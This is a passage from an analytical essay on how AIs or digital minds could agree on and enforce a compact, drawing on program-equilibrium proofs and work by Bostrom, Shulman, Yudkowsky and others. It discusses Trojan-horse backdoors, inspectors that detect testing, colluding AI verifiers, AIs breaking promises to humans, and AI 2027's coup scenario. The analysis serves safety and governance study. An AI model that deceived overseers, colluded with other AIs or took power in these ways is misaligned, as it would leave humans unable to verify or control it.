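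The theorem avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch and colleagues outline the argument with the sentence "If this sentence is verified, then the agents will cooperate". If the agents could verify the sentence, they could also verify that they will cooperate, and so they would cooperate. This is what the sentence claims, so it is true. This reasoning can be turned into a formal verification of the sentence, so the agents cooperate.

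A pair of FairBots is also stable. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument and treats the pair as an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects loses the other's cooperation. Unlike programs that compare texts, FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or, within limits, different axioms.

Against a program that cooperates with everyone, FairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot, but it exploits unconditional cooperators. They defend the exploitation by comparing an unconditional cooperator to a cold virus. The virus could mutate and make you much sicker, but you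 don't owe it anything for failing to do so, because its behaviour doesn't depend on any prediction of what you will do.

### What can go wrong with proofs

Real minds cannot search for proofs forever, so Critch and colleagues studied programs that consider only proofs up to some maximum length. A wary program, like FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If the maximum length is large enough, two wary programs cooperate with each other, but two trusting programs both defect, even though a trusting program never exploits anyone. Both results again follow from Löb's theorem, in a version for bounded proofs. For trusting programs, the self-fulfilling proof is a proof of mutual defection.

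This result is hard to guess. When Critch and colleagues described the wary pair to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect. The result also suggests a danger in sudden openness. Two minds might be at peace partly because neither can read the other well enough to be sure of an attack. If they publish their source code, each might find a proof that the other will attack, and attack in response. Critch and colleagues advise institutions to consider replacing trusting policies with wary ones before becoming transparent.

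Too little computing power can also make a program misjudge a simple opponent. Consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. If it checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, because the proof of that defection is longer than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

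The time needed to search blindly through all possible proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But checking a given proof is far easier than finding one, so the parties could attach a proof to the treaty. They also don't need complete certainty. Suppose each program cooperates with probability 0.95 once it has proved that the other will cooperate with at least that probability. Both then cooperate at least 90% of the time.

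Critch and colleagues conjecture that a wary program would exploit a trusting one, but they could not prove it. Barasz and colleagues note that three agents who must divide a prize by majority pose a harder problem than two agents who only have to cooperate. They also say that their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, mainly because the agents in their model exchange source code with perfect reliability. In reality, A could show B one program and run another. Hardware that signs a record of what it is running might prevent this, but B would then have to trust whoever made the hardware.

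### Why reading code is far from reading a mind

FairBot is only a few lines of code, but today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network performs well. The program that runs the network is fairly short, but reading it reveals almost nothing about the network's goals. Reading the weights doesn't help much either. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay generally hopeful about deals between AIs, concedes that inspecting a model's weights does not by itself show how the model will behave.

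The essay adds that every method of verification must also be verified. If B examines A's weights with some tool, B first has to know that the tool works on a mind that may have been designed to fool it. If A hands over its training records, B has to check that A didn't forge them.

A compact also depends on what the parties will want later. *If Anyone Builds It* stresses that an AI that sincerely claims to have bound itself may be mistaken about how it will think once it becomes more intelligent. Most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. B would therefore need to predict what A's successors will want, as well as examine what A wants now.

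Some proposals for treaties between humans avoid the problem by measuring something else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation used to train AI and verify the limits by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can count chips, which could show that A has no secret data centre but not what A intends to do with its declared ones. *Law-Following AI 3* explains that intentions matter because states and companies act only through agents, so others are reluctant to sign with a party that can't show its agents will comply. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests building AI agents that follow their principals' instructions except when doing so would breach a designated treaty. This would be a useful commitment if outsiders could confirm that the agents have this exception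 built in, which brings back the problem of reading a trained network.

*Freeing Thucydides* replies that an agreement needs only enough verification, not perfect verification. That's right, but how much is enough depends on how much war would destroy. In the running example, A gets 0.58 from the deal and 0.48 from fighting. If betrayal would leave A with nothing, A should sign once it is more than about 83% sure that B will keep its promises. If war would destroy only 2% of the total instead of 20%, an equal division of the savings would give A 0.598, compared with 0.588 from fighting, and A would have to be more than 98% sure. An agreement will therefore need much better inspection if wars between digital minds turn out to destroy little than if they are ruinous.

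### Two ways to trust a treaty bot

If A and B trust a treaty bot to enforce their agreement, they no longer need to understand everything about each other's motives, as long as both understand the bot and it is strong enough to hold them to the terms. This should be easier, because they can design the bot to be understandable, but it still won't be easy. Bostrom and Shulman think many applications would need a treaty bot with at least human-level general intelligence, so it couldn't be a ten-line program like FairBot.

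One suggested way for two distrustful parties, A and B, to gain confidence in a bot is to build it together and make it transparent to both. This fails if either party can't detect a subtle flaw that the other has introduced. For example, B might add a Trojan horse, a hidden function that hands B control of the bot when it receives a secret 128-bit message. A couldn't find the message by trial and error, because testing a billion messages a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about a trillionth of the possibilities. A would have to find the function by understanding the bot's design, which it may be unable to do if it is less capable than B.

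In the other method, the less capable party designs the bot and the more capable party inspects it. If B is the more capable party, A can be fairly confident that B hid no functions in the bot, and B can find any that A hid. The method fails if A can't design a good enough treaty bot. Even if A can, B might find an accidental weakness in the design, accept the bot without mentioning the weakness, and exploit it later.

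Both methods therefore work best between near equals. If B is far more capable than A, B can hide things from A during joint construction, and A may not be able to build anything that could restrain B. Bostrom and Shulman also expect enforcement bots to be easier to trust within one organization than between rivals, because an organization may already trust the people who develop them. Each party might thus have reliable enforcement bots of its own long before any two parties can agree on shared ones.

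The parties could risk less on any single check. *If Anyone Builds It* describes two superintelligences that supervise the construction of a third and transfer power to it in small steps, until it can carry out the deal itself. If the third misbehaves early, it does little damage. But a well-designed Trojan horse would wait until it had most of the power, so good behaviour in the early steps is weak evidence of how it will behave in the last ones.

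### Inspectors that forget

Inspecting for treaty violations also exposes military secrets. In the earlier example, B could not prove its strength without revealing the flaw in A's defences. An inspector that could confirm B's claim and then forget the details would solve this problem.

Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that has full access to private hardware, reports whether it found anything illegal, and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be open so that everyone could check how it works. Shulman had described a more elaborate arrangement for his joint teams of emulations. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. Its messages to the outside must be public, and short to prevent hidden codes. Each member has an independent way to raise the alarm. The team also regularly returns to a state saved before the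 inspection, so a country can admit it without fearing that what it learns will later help an attacker.

Forgetting also has drawbacks. An inspector restored to the same saved state every morning can't learn from experience, so a host that discovers how to fool it once can do so every day. The host also controls much of what the inspector sees, and Bostrom and Shulman expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide. Each yes-or-no answer may also leak a little information, and a thousand answers to carefully chosen questions could reveal a good deal, even if the inspector remembers none of them.

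A and B can also thoroughly test one inspector and then deploy exact copies of it, which start with the same motives. Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a limited time, before its values have a chance to change. Keeping an enforcer unchanged for ages is harder. If 3,000 independent tests produce no betrayal, A can be about 95% confident that the betrayal rate is below one in a thousand in situations like the tests. But the situation that matters most may not resemble any of the tests, especially if the inspector can tell when it is being tested.

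Copying also helps attackers. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody with an exact copy of a mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses and then use them against the other copies. A compact enforced by a billion identical inspectors might therefore fail because of a single weakness. Using several kinds of inspector from different designers would reduce this risk, although each kind would need its own tests.

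### Parties that cannot check

Humans are in the worst position of any potential party, because they probably couldn't verify any of this for themselves. *If Anyone Builds It* compares them to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, so for a buyer who can't tell them apart, the purchase is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. But sellers who can recognize such a buyer will bring out the broken ones. Similarly, an AI could keep its promises to minds that can read it and break its promises to humans. It might offer humans tools for checking its honesty, but they couldn't be sure that the tools worked.

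If Anyone Builds It concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small share of its resources to keep a promise to humans. This assumes that the AI doesn't value keeping promises for its own sake and that nobody else is around to enforce the deal. In a compact, other digital minds could check that each party will keep its promises. Humans would then have to rely on those minds, much as most people rely on engineers to judge whether a bridge is safe. Bostrom and Shulman describe how such trust might spread. Different people trust different authorities, each of which can verify a particular AI. If those AIs all reach the same conclusion, people can agree on it.

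The weakness of this arrangement is that the minds checking the protective clause could collude. They might also be the ones that would divide the humans' share if the clause were removed. Like the inspector in Yudkowsky's staples-and-paperclips example, a checker could gain by approving something it knows to be harmful. Agreement among ten AIs is good evidence only if at least one of them would lose by joining in a lie and could prove the truth to someone able to act on it.

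*Freeing Thucydides* argues that human trust won't be a great obstacle, since leaders will already depend on AIs to run their armies and economies when those AIs recommend a deal. That dependence makes humans more likely to accept a compact, but it isn't evidence that the AIs are honest. Digital minds might also have trouble trusting humans, because they can't read a human's source code and humans can't rewrite their own motives to make a promise binding. A mind that reasons like PrudentBot might see a human population as rather like the cold virus if the population's behaviour didn't depend on what it could predict about other minds.

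### How a false assurance would come to light

A false assurance might first show up as a disagreement between inspectors. In Shulman's joint teams, a single member can alert everyone, so a party that wants to hide a violation has to deceive or corrupt every lineage on the team. A member could raise a false alarm to start a fight, so an alarm isn't proof of a violation, but repeated alarms from one lineage with no agreed explanation would mean that either the host or that lineage is lying. Complete silence is harder to interpret, because there would be no alarms if the host were complying or if the whole team had been corrupted.

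Physical records can reveal cheating without anyone having to read minds, because they can show that a party uses more electricity or has bought more chips than its declared computers account for. Staged opportunities to cheat might also expose a hidden motive. The parties could give copies of the treaty bot convincing but false evidence that they could safely seize power for one party. If even one copy tried to do so, that would justify withdrawing them all.

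Parties might also reveal an intent to cheat while designing the checks. A party may be hiding something if it insists on an obscure component of the treaty bot and won't explain it, accepts only inspection tools it made itself, or objects to keeping sealed copies of the original bot. Those copies would be valuable because tools for reading minds may improve, and a later examination could find a Trojan horse that nobody could detect at the signing. Finding it would help only if the parties could still replace the bot.

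If all these checks fail, there will be no warning before a party breaks its promises. Humans would probably be the last to notice the betrayal, because a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than they do has the equivalent of almost three years to act in a single day.

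## Enforcing the compact over long periods

After the parties agree on terms and check one another's promises, the common agency has to enforce those terms for as long as the compact is meant to protect anyone. A short calculation shows how stable the "ultra-stable peace" that Bostrom and Shulman call for would have to be.

Suppose again that a human lifetime contains 80,000 subjective years (years as the minds experience them). If the compact has the same chance $r$ of collapsing in every subjective year, its chance of lasting a human lifetime is $(1-r)^{80{,}000}$. For that to be 99%, $r$ must be about 1 in 8 million. A state that lasts 200 years is durable by human standards, but a compact that collapsed every 200 subjective years would collapse 400 times in a human lifetime. Even if each collapse had a 99% chance of leaving humans unharmed, a person would have less than a 2% chance of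 getting through all of them unharmed.

The risk need not stay constant, however. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each stage carries a 1% risk of collapse and lasts twice as long as the one before. Thirteen stages cover more than 80,000 years, and the compact has about an 88% chance of surviving them all. Seventeen stages cover more than a million years, and the chance falls only to about 84%. At a constant risk of 1% per decade, the chance of lasting even 10,000 years would be about 1 in 23,000.

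So a compact could start out fairly fragile and still last, provided it keeps getting safer. More than half of the risk falls in the first seven of the thirteen stages. Those stages would be over in about fifteen months on the human calendar, so humans would have very little time to notice a problem.

### Why past governments fell

The fullest argument that institutions could become this stable is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but not superintelligence. They consider what well-resourced actors could build if they wanted stability, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to build it. Their conclusion closely fits a compact. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers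 agreed to set up an AGI-based institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

History seems to suggest that the compact would not last, but outsiders ended many past regimes, and a world government would have no outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

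Leaders also grow old and die, and their successors want different things. Digital minds don't have to age, and an institution can keep spare copies of them. It isn't clear how much stability this would add. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

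New technology has changed values too. Agriculture favoured hierarchies, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, when all major technologies have been invented. But the parties would probably form the compact long before that, during the fastest technological change in history, so new technology would destabilise values most in the compact's early period, when it was weakest.

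### Keeping the terms fixed

A long-lived institution needs an accurate record of its purpose. Digital storage makes this the easiest part of the problem. Suppose the agency keeps nine copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. Every night a program resets each bit to the value held by most copies. A lasting error then requires at least five copies to get the same bit wrong on the same day, which has a probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-28}$. Even for a file of a quadrillion bits, the chance of any lasting error in a million calendar years is only about 1 in 20,000. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so the agency would have to keep them far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy them all.

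The file could contain a whole mind, which would help with cases that the founding terms don't clearly cover. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could start a fresh copy of a stored judge, explain the case and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Suppose the terms ban weapons that could destroy another party, and 5,000 subjective years later somebody builds a machine for moving asteroids. The judge has never heard of such a machine, and whoever explains it could slant the explanation. The agency could start a hundred copies of the judge and give them the same facts and arguments in different orders. The order hardly matters if ninety-eight copies agree, but a split of fifty-five to forty-five means the ruling depends on it, which Finnveden and colleagues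 treat as a possible sign of value drift (a gradual change in what a mind wants). Another sign is that a less-informed copy, given a fair summary of what a better-informed copy now wants, is confident that the better-informed copy has deviated from a rule the less-informed one never wanted broken. A cautious agency could respond by choosing an option that is certainly not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best, and by keeping its minds away from the argument that caused the problem in future.

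Majority votes remove only random drift, because copies that all share a flaw will agree on the same wrong answer. A and B would also want different judges, a problem that a single ruler doesn't have. If they stored one each, the two judges would probably disagree about the cases that the terms left open, and A and B would have to bargain again. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the parties could jointly design an AI to embody their compromise. This would avoid the deadlock only if both parties could trust the AI.

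### Making the agency impossible to overthrow

*AGI and Lock-in* next considers a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of agents that reliably share its aims, and tries to stay in power. Its own agents can do all the essential work, so a strike can't bring it down. Natural disasters aren't much of a threat either. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and AIs with nuclear power could survive the years of darkness after an asteroid impact, which would starve humans. The remaining danger is an attack, which the institution can watch for.

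In the most extreme case, the institution could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. One watcher would therefore cost nearly $90,000 a year, and eight billion would cost about seven times the world's annual output. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If they fell tenfold per decade, the total cost after two decades would be about 7% of 2022 world output, and an economy with AGI would be much richer.

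Under a compact, though, most of those who need watching would be digital minds. Giving each one a watcher of similar size would use half of all computing power, and the watcher might still fail to understand what a more capable mind was doing. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the institution might have to stay at the frontier of AI, possibly by banning anything better than its own systems. They think far less surveillance than this would probably be enough, since the institution mainly has to control military capabilities and stop anyone from escaping its reach. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. A hack could perhaps do worldwide damage in a centralized world that it couldn't do in a decentralized one.

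### Loyalty by copying

An agency this powerful needs staff who won't use it for their own purposes. Shulman argues that self-sacrificing superorganisms could supply them. The agency would test copies and regularly replace them, as with treaty inspectors, but would do so for a whole army, police force and bureaucracy.

This requires minds that accept their own deletion. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive having their body destroyed and an exact copy built elsewhere. Someone who believes this might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. The operators could choose candidates with these attitudes and strengthen those attitudes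 by testing different kinds of education on many copies and keeping the methods that worked.

Since constant resets prevent learning, Finnveden and colleagues would let some minds work for longer under the supervision of fresher copies. For example, a researcher might spend a long time on a problem, but a copy that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design. The fresher copy is less likely to have drifted but less likely to understand what it is approving.

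In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would extend very far. He notes that values are more unified within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Copying a single version also sacrifices specialization, because the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits using few resources.

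His historical pattern is weaker evidence about digital minds, because families and nations could never copy their members or restore them to an earlier state. The loss of specialization is a more serious objection, but it mainly affects societies that run everything with one lineage, and a compact needs this kind of loyalty only from its enforcers. Property rights don't remove that need, since somebody has to enforce them, and among rivals this powerful the agency would have to do it.

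### Defection by members

A party that wants to leave the compact can prepare on computers it hasn't declared. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. Inspections would have to be frequent, because a hidden group running at 1,000 times human speed would have about 83 subjective years to plan between monthly inspections.

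A hidden group could also grow quickly. Shulman considers economies that double in size every few weeks. Suppose the group starts with a thousandth of everyone else's output and doubles every two weeks, while the others obey the compact's limits on growth and double every four. The group would catch up in about forty weeks. Long before then, it would be using so much electricity that inspectors would almost certainly notice, so the greater danger is probably a small group that finds a weakness it can exploit early.

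Parties might also revolt together. Suppose the agency commands 40% of all military force and ten parties hold 6% each. If force adds up, the agency can defeat any six parties (36%) but not any seven (42%). Human rebels find it hard to organize such a broad revolt because each fears that the others will back out. Digital minds that can bind themselves may not have this difficulty. Bostrom and Shulman also worry that such techniques could bind individuals ever more tightly to factions at the expense of neutral institutions. MacAskill describes how this could become irreversible if a follower edits its own mind so that it wants to obey its leader and wants to keep wanting to.

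In this simple model, an agency with more than half of all force would be safe from any coalition, but the parties to the compact could not resist it if it went wrong. *AGI and Lock-in* begins with an institution that is already dominant, whereas the parties to a compact have to create one by giving up their own means of defence. How much they dare to give up depends on how well they could check the agency beforehand.

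Punishment may not deter some of the parties. Legal systems assume that individuals fear for themselves, but a superorganism could send a thousand of its members on missions that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, giving it about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Shulman applies the same reasoning to war. A first strike that would destroy the enemy completely, but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attackers, would horrify ordinary individuals. A superorganism could rebuild its numbers with captured resources and might regard the losses as routine.

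Bostrom and Shulman suggest directing sanctions at the goals of such a group, or at whoever created its members. In the running example, B holds 0.42 of everything. Suppose a revolt has a 10% chance of giving B the whole, and the agency confiscates part of B's share if the revolt fails. If B cares only about the average size of its share, the threat of losing about 0.065, roughly 15% of what it has, is enough to deter it. The penalty needed rises with B's chance of winning, and above 42% even the loss of its entire share is not enough. Sanctions can therefore restrain a self-sacrificing group only while the agency is clearly stronger.

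Some values would make restraint harder still. In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses "locust-like" values, which favour only growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A mind that wants paperclips would agree to avoid a wasteful race through space, because the waste would leave it with fewer paperclips. A locust-like mind might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and would have no reason to consider this wasteful. Carlsmith concludes that coordination can't solve the problem. He is right about agreements to grow more slowly, though even a locust-like mind should prefer a guaranteed territory to a war it would lose. It would still exploit any gap in enforcement, so the safest policy is to prevent such minds from being created or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of this kind of control,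 but he also finds it frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

### Minds that never agreed

Most of the minds living under a compact would never have consented to it. If the population doubles every month, the founders will make up only about 1 in 4,000 of it after a year. Consent is least difficult to obtain for copies. Hanson suggests that an emulation could accept the terms of its copies' lives before they exist, including the condition that a copy's life ends when it can no longer pay for itself. A copy starts out with the same opinions as the mind that accepted those terms, although it may change its mind when its money runs out.

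The designers of new minds can give them preferences that make them approve of the compact. MacAskill expects future dictators to do this. Their subjects would be designed to sincerely support the regime, so it wouldn't need to watch them. The same method would stabilize a good compact, but the approval of these minds would not be evidence that the compact was good. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard if somebody has engineered it. They recommend creating minds whose preferences don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population, which is a weaker requirement than loyalty and would leave room for disagreement.

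The agency enforcing the compact would have to regulate the creation of minds, because a party that could make them freely might raise an army of dissenters. But an agency with complete control over their creation could decide what every later generation wants.

### Settlements too distant to police

Supervision becomes impractical over interstellar distances. A message to the nearest star and an immediate reply would take about eight and a half years, which is equivalent to 8,500 years for minds running a thousand times faster than humans. Shulman notes that dispersal in space could make a singleton infeasible, so the parties would have to form one before dispersing. They might not have long to do so, since by MacAskill's estimate the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed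 of light.

The agency could stop unauthorized departures, or it could send its own settlers first and claim everything within reach. Finnveden and colleagues argue that stability is possible across great distances as long as each expedition carries stable values. Every settlement would also keep an exact copy of a procedure for resolving differences, for use if two branches met again after developing separately.

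The number of settlements makes this plan much harder to carry out. If there are 100 billion of them and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning the compact, about a hundred will do so. The harm they could do depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. MacAskill thinks that star systems may be much easier to hold than to conquer. A hundred rebel systems would then be little threat to the rest, but the agency couldn't rescue anyone inside them either. If attack is easier, a single locust-like settlement could threaten everyone. Carlsmith says he often meets people who are confident that defence has the advantage in space, but he plainly doesn't share their confidence.

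Alien civilizations could also disrupt a compact, since they might already be stronger than the agency when they meet it. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the most likely way for an otherwise locked-in order to end. According to the best models they know of, the first encounter is probably billions of years away.

### The case against permanence

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information could be preserved and outside disruption prevented. They are less certain that AIs would keep their original goals, although they know of no specific, credible objection. The difficulty is that goals may not be separable from the rest of a mind. If an AI's goals were written in a separate file, error correction could protect the file while the AI learned. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which change with experience. Error correction ensures that a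 computer stores and runs a mind correctly, but it can't prevent the mind from reaching a new conclusion. Goals also depend on concepts. A mind that wants to preserve "territory" may no longer know what it wants if it learns that physics works differently from what it believed.

An institution that feared drift enough could halt philosophy and, in the extreme case, technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability is possible for millions of years on Earth, largely because it is compatible with complete stagnation. For a trillion years, they think stability is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aliens aside, and that its feasibility deserves a probability of at least 20%. A compact that only had to outlast a human lifetime would need to stay stable for much less time, but it would have to do so during rapid change, and they are most confident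 about a society that has stopped changing. The agreement between several of these works is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Shulman is an author of three of them.

A durable order would also preserve its founders' mistakes. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new people who grow up without their elders' convictions, and he warns that the ability to design minds could end it. He estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will be settled this century, so early errors could do great damage. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* argues that some kinds of systems decay over time, and that global governance may increase this risk for the world as a whole. If so, an agency could keep its rules intact while getting worse at everything else.

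The methods of enforcement also raise moral problems. Shulman writes that a staff of loyal copies could uphold either a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent totalitarianism. Bostrom and Shulman add that despots with such tools would be harder to overthrow, so they would have less need to accommodate popular interests. And if digital minds have interests that matter morally, routinely resetting and deleting them might be terrible even if it helped enforce a good compact. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this but think it may be possible to design minds that such treatment wouldn't harm.

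These objections favour making only a few things permanent. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early on, particularly changes that could remove the desire to reverse them. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to change only through a few endorsed processes, such as voting or moral reflection. The parties would then have to decide who can vote and which terms voters can change.

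## Whether humans would be included in the founding terms

Voting rules can protect humans only if the founding terms give humans something to protect. Humans might get a protective clause as a party to the compact with something to offer or threaten, or one of the digital parties might insist on the clause for them. The case for expecting such a clause rests mainly on four claims: humans may still be powerful when the minds make the compact, protecting them would take very few resources, some of the minds may care about them, and a common law among digital minds may cover humans too.

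### What humans could bargain with

Humans can have bargaining power even if they would probably lose a war. Suppose two digital minds, A and B, would together defeat humans 99 times out of 100 and lose everything the other time. If A and B care only about their average share, they should prefer any deal that leaves humans less than 1% over a war. Humans could pose a threat of this size early on, because they would still run the power stations and chip factories and could switch computers off.

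This kind of protection has a time limit. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes an AI called Agent-5 that could plausibly stage a coup at the end of 2027. It waits because humans might still stop it, and because delaying space colonization by a few years would lose it only a sliver of what it could eventually reach. By 2029 the AIs could easily overpower everyone. Humans are therefore like B in the earlier example where A's strength was about to grow. The longer they wait, the less they can get, so they would have to exchange their temporary strength for a guarantee that outlasts it.

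In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. If twenty superintelligences shared the world with humanity, he expects the twenty would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. A program like FairBot would find no proof that a human population will cooperate, and humans couldn't read the program well enough to make their behaviour depend on it.

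This is a strong argument that humans would not be a party to the agreement, but a weaker one that they would not benefit from it. Adults can make a small child the beneficiary of a trust even though she can't negotiate its terms. To be included in this way, humans would need at least one digital mind that wanted them to do well and could bargain with the others as an equal.

### How little protection would cost

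Shulman and Bostrom's case for a compromise begins with super-beneficiaries, which are beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind could be one because it costs less to support than a human, or because its designers gave it more intense pleasures or wants that are easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- Policy A gives 100% of resources to humans.
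- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, Policy C is about 99.99% as good as Policy B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, Policy C may also be more than 90% as good as Policy A, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. A ten-thousandth of the Sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity uses now. Shared among eight billion people, it would give each person about a quarter of the power all of humanity uses now.

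The 90% figure depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. If every tenfold increase in wealth improves the future by the same amount, Policy C would be only about 70% as good for humans as Policy A, because the Sun's whole output is about 13 tenfold steps above what humanity uses today and a ten-thousandth of it is about 9 steps above. With a hundred billion stars like the Sun, Policy C would be about 84% as good. Even at 70%, Policy C would be attractive to anyone who might otherwise lose everything, since a coin toss between A and B is worth only about half of the best outcome to either side.

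But a party that is sure of getting Policy B has no such reason to compromise. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of the light by leaving a hole for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18, and he won't send you $77.18 just because he can afford to. Under Policy C, the equivalent amount would be $17 million.

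The comparison shows that even a small sacrifice needs a reason, but not that no reason exists. After the fire at Notre-Dame in 2019, Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, because they cared about it or about how they would look. When the sacrifice is small, a weak reason is enough to give something up. A mind that cares only about its average share should accept Policy C if it sees more than a 1 in 10,000 chance that excluding humans would lose it everything. For sparing only the sunlight, the threshold is about 1 in 2.2 billion. The mind could lose everything if, for example, another party retaliated on the humans' behalf or humans had a weapon that nobody had found.

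Even a tiny risk from humans can also count against including them. If leaving them alive and free gave them a 1 in 1,000 chance of building a rival AI that took everything, the minds' expected loss would be ten times the humans' share under Policy C. A common agency that already inspects all powerful computers could remove most of that risk. It would probably do so by forbidding humans to build advanced AI, so humans might keep their safety and wealth but lose a good deal of freedom.

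Humans probably couldn't rely on being able to support themselves financially. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if producers keep making digital minds as long as it is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running one. That might be too little for a human to live on. People who own land or shares would have another income, but only as long as the agency recognized their ownership.

### Minds that care about humans

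One party that cares about humans might be enough. Suppose A holds 58% of everything under the compact and is willing to give humans a thousandth of its share. Humans would then receive 0.058% of everything, nearly six times as much as under Policy C. B wouldn't have to care about humans, because the gift would come from A's share. B would only have to agree that the agency should protect the gift like A's other property.

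Some digital minds would have reasons to care about humans. An emulation of a human brain might remember its parents and have living children. An AI might have the goals its developers intended. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that we may give more consideration to beings in our own communities than to remote strangers. They use it to argue that people might owe more to an AI colleague than to a human on the other side of the world, but an AI that accepted the principle might apply it to the humans it had worked with.

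A digital mind might care about something close to humans and find an easier way to get it than by protecting humans. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an AI kills almost everyone and later fills offices with bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit at screens and excitedly approve of everything it does. These satisfy some of the drives the AI acquired in training. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves. A digital mind could sincerely ask for a clause protecting "humans" and mean creatures like these.

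Moral concern could also lead a mind to give humans nothing. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. They observe that on a simple utilitarian view, humans who are no longer useful should hand everything to super-beneficiaries and perish. A compassionate mind with that view might be more dangerous to humans than a selfish one that wanted only its own share.

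Shulman and Bostrom reject this conclusion as a guide to policy, largely because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right. They find it more plausible to set aside some resources for existing humans, even if those resources would probably do more good elsewhere. They also take seriously the objection that privileges for humans might resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer that most people already accept special protection for groups with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. This argument might convince a digital mind that was uncertain about ethics, but it would not convince one that was confident in utilitarianism.

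### A law that covers everyone

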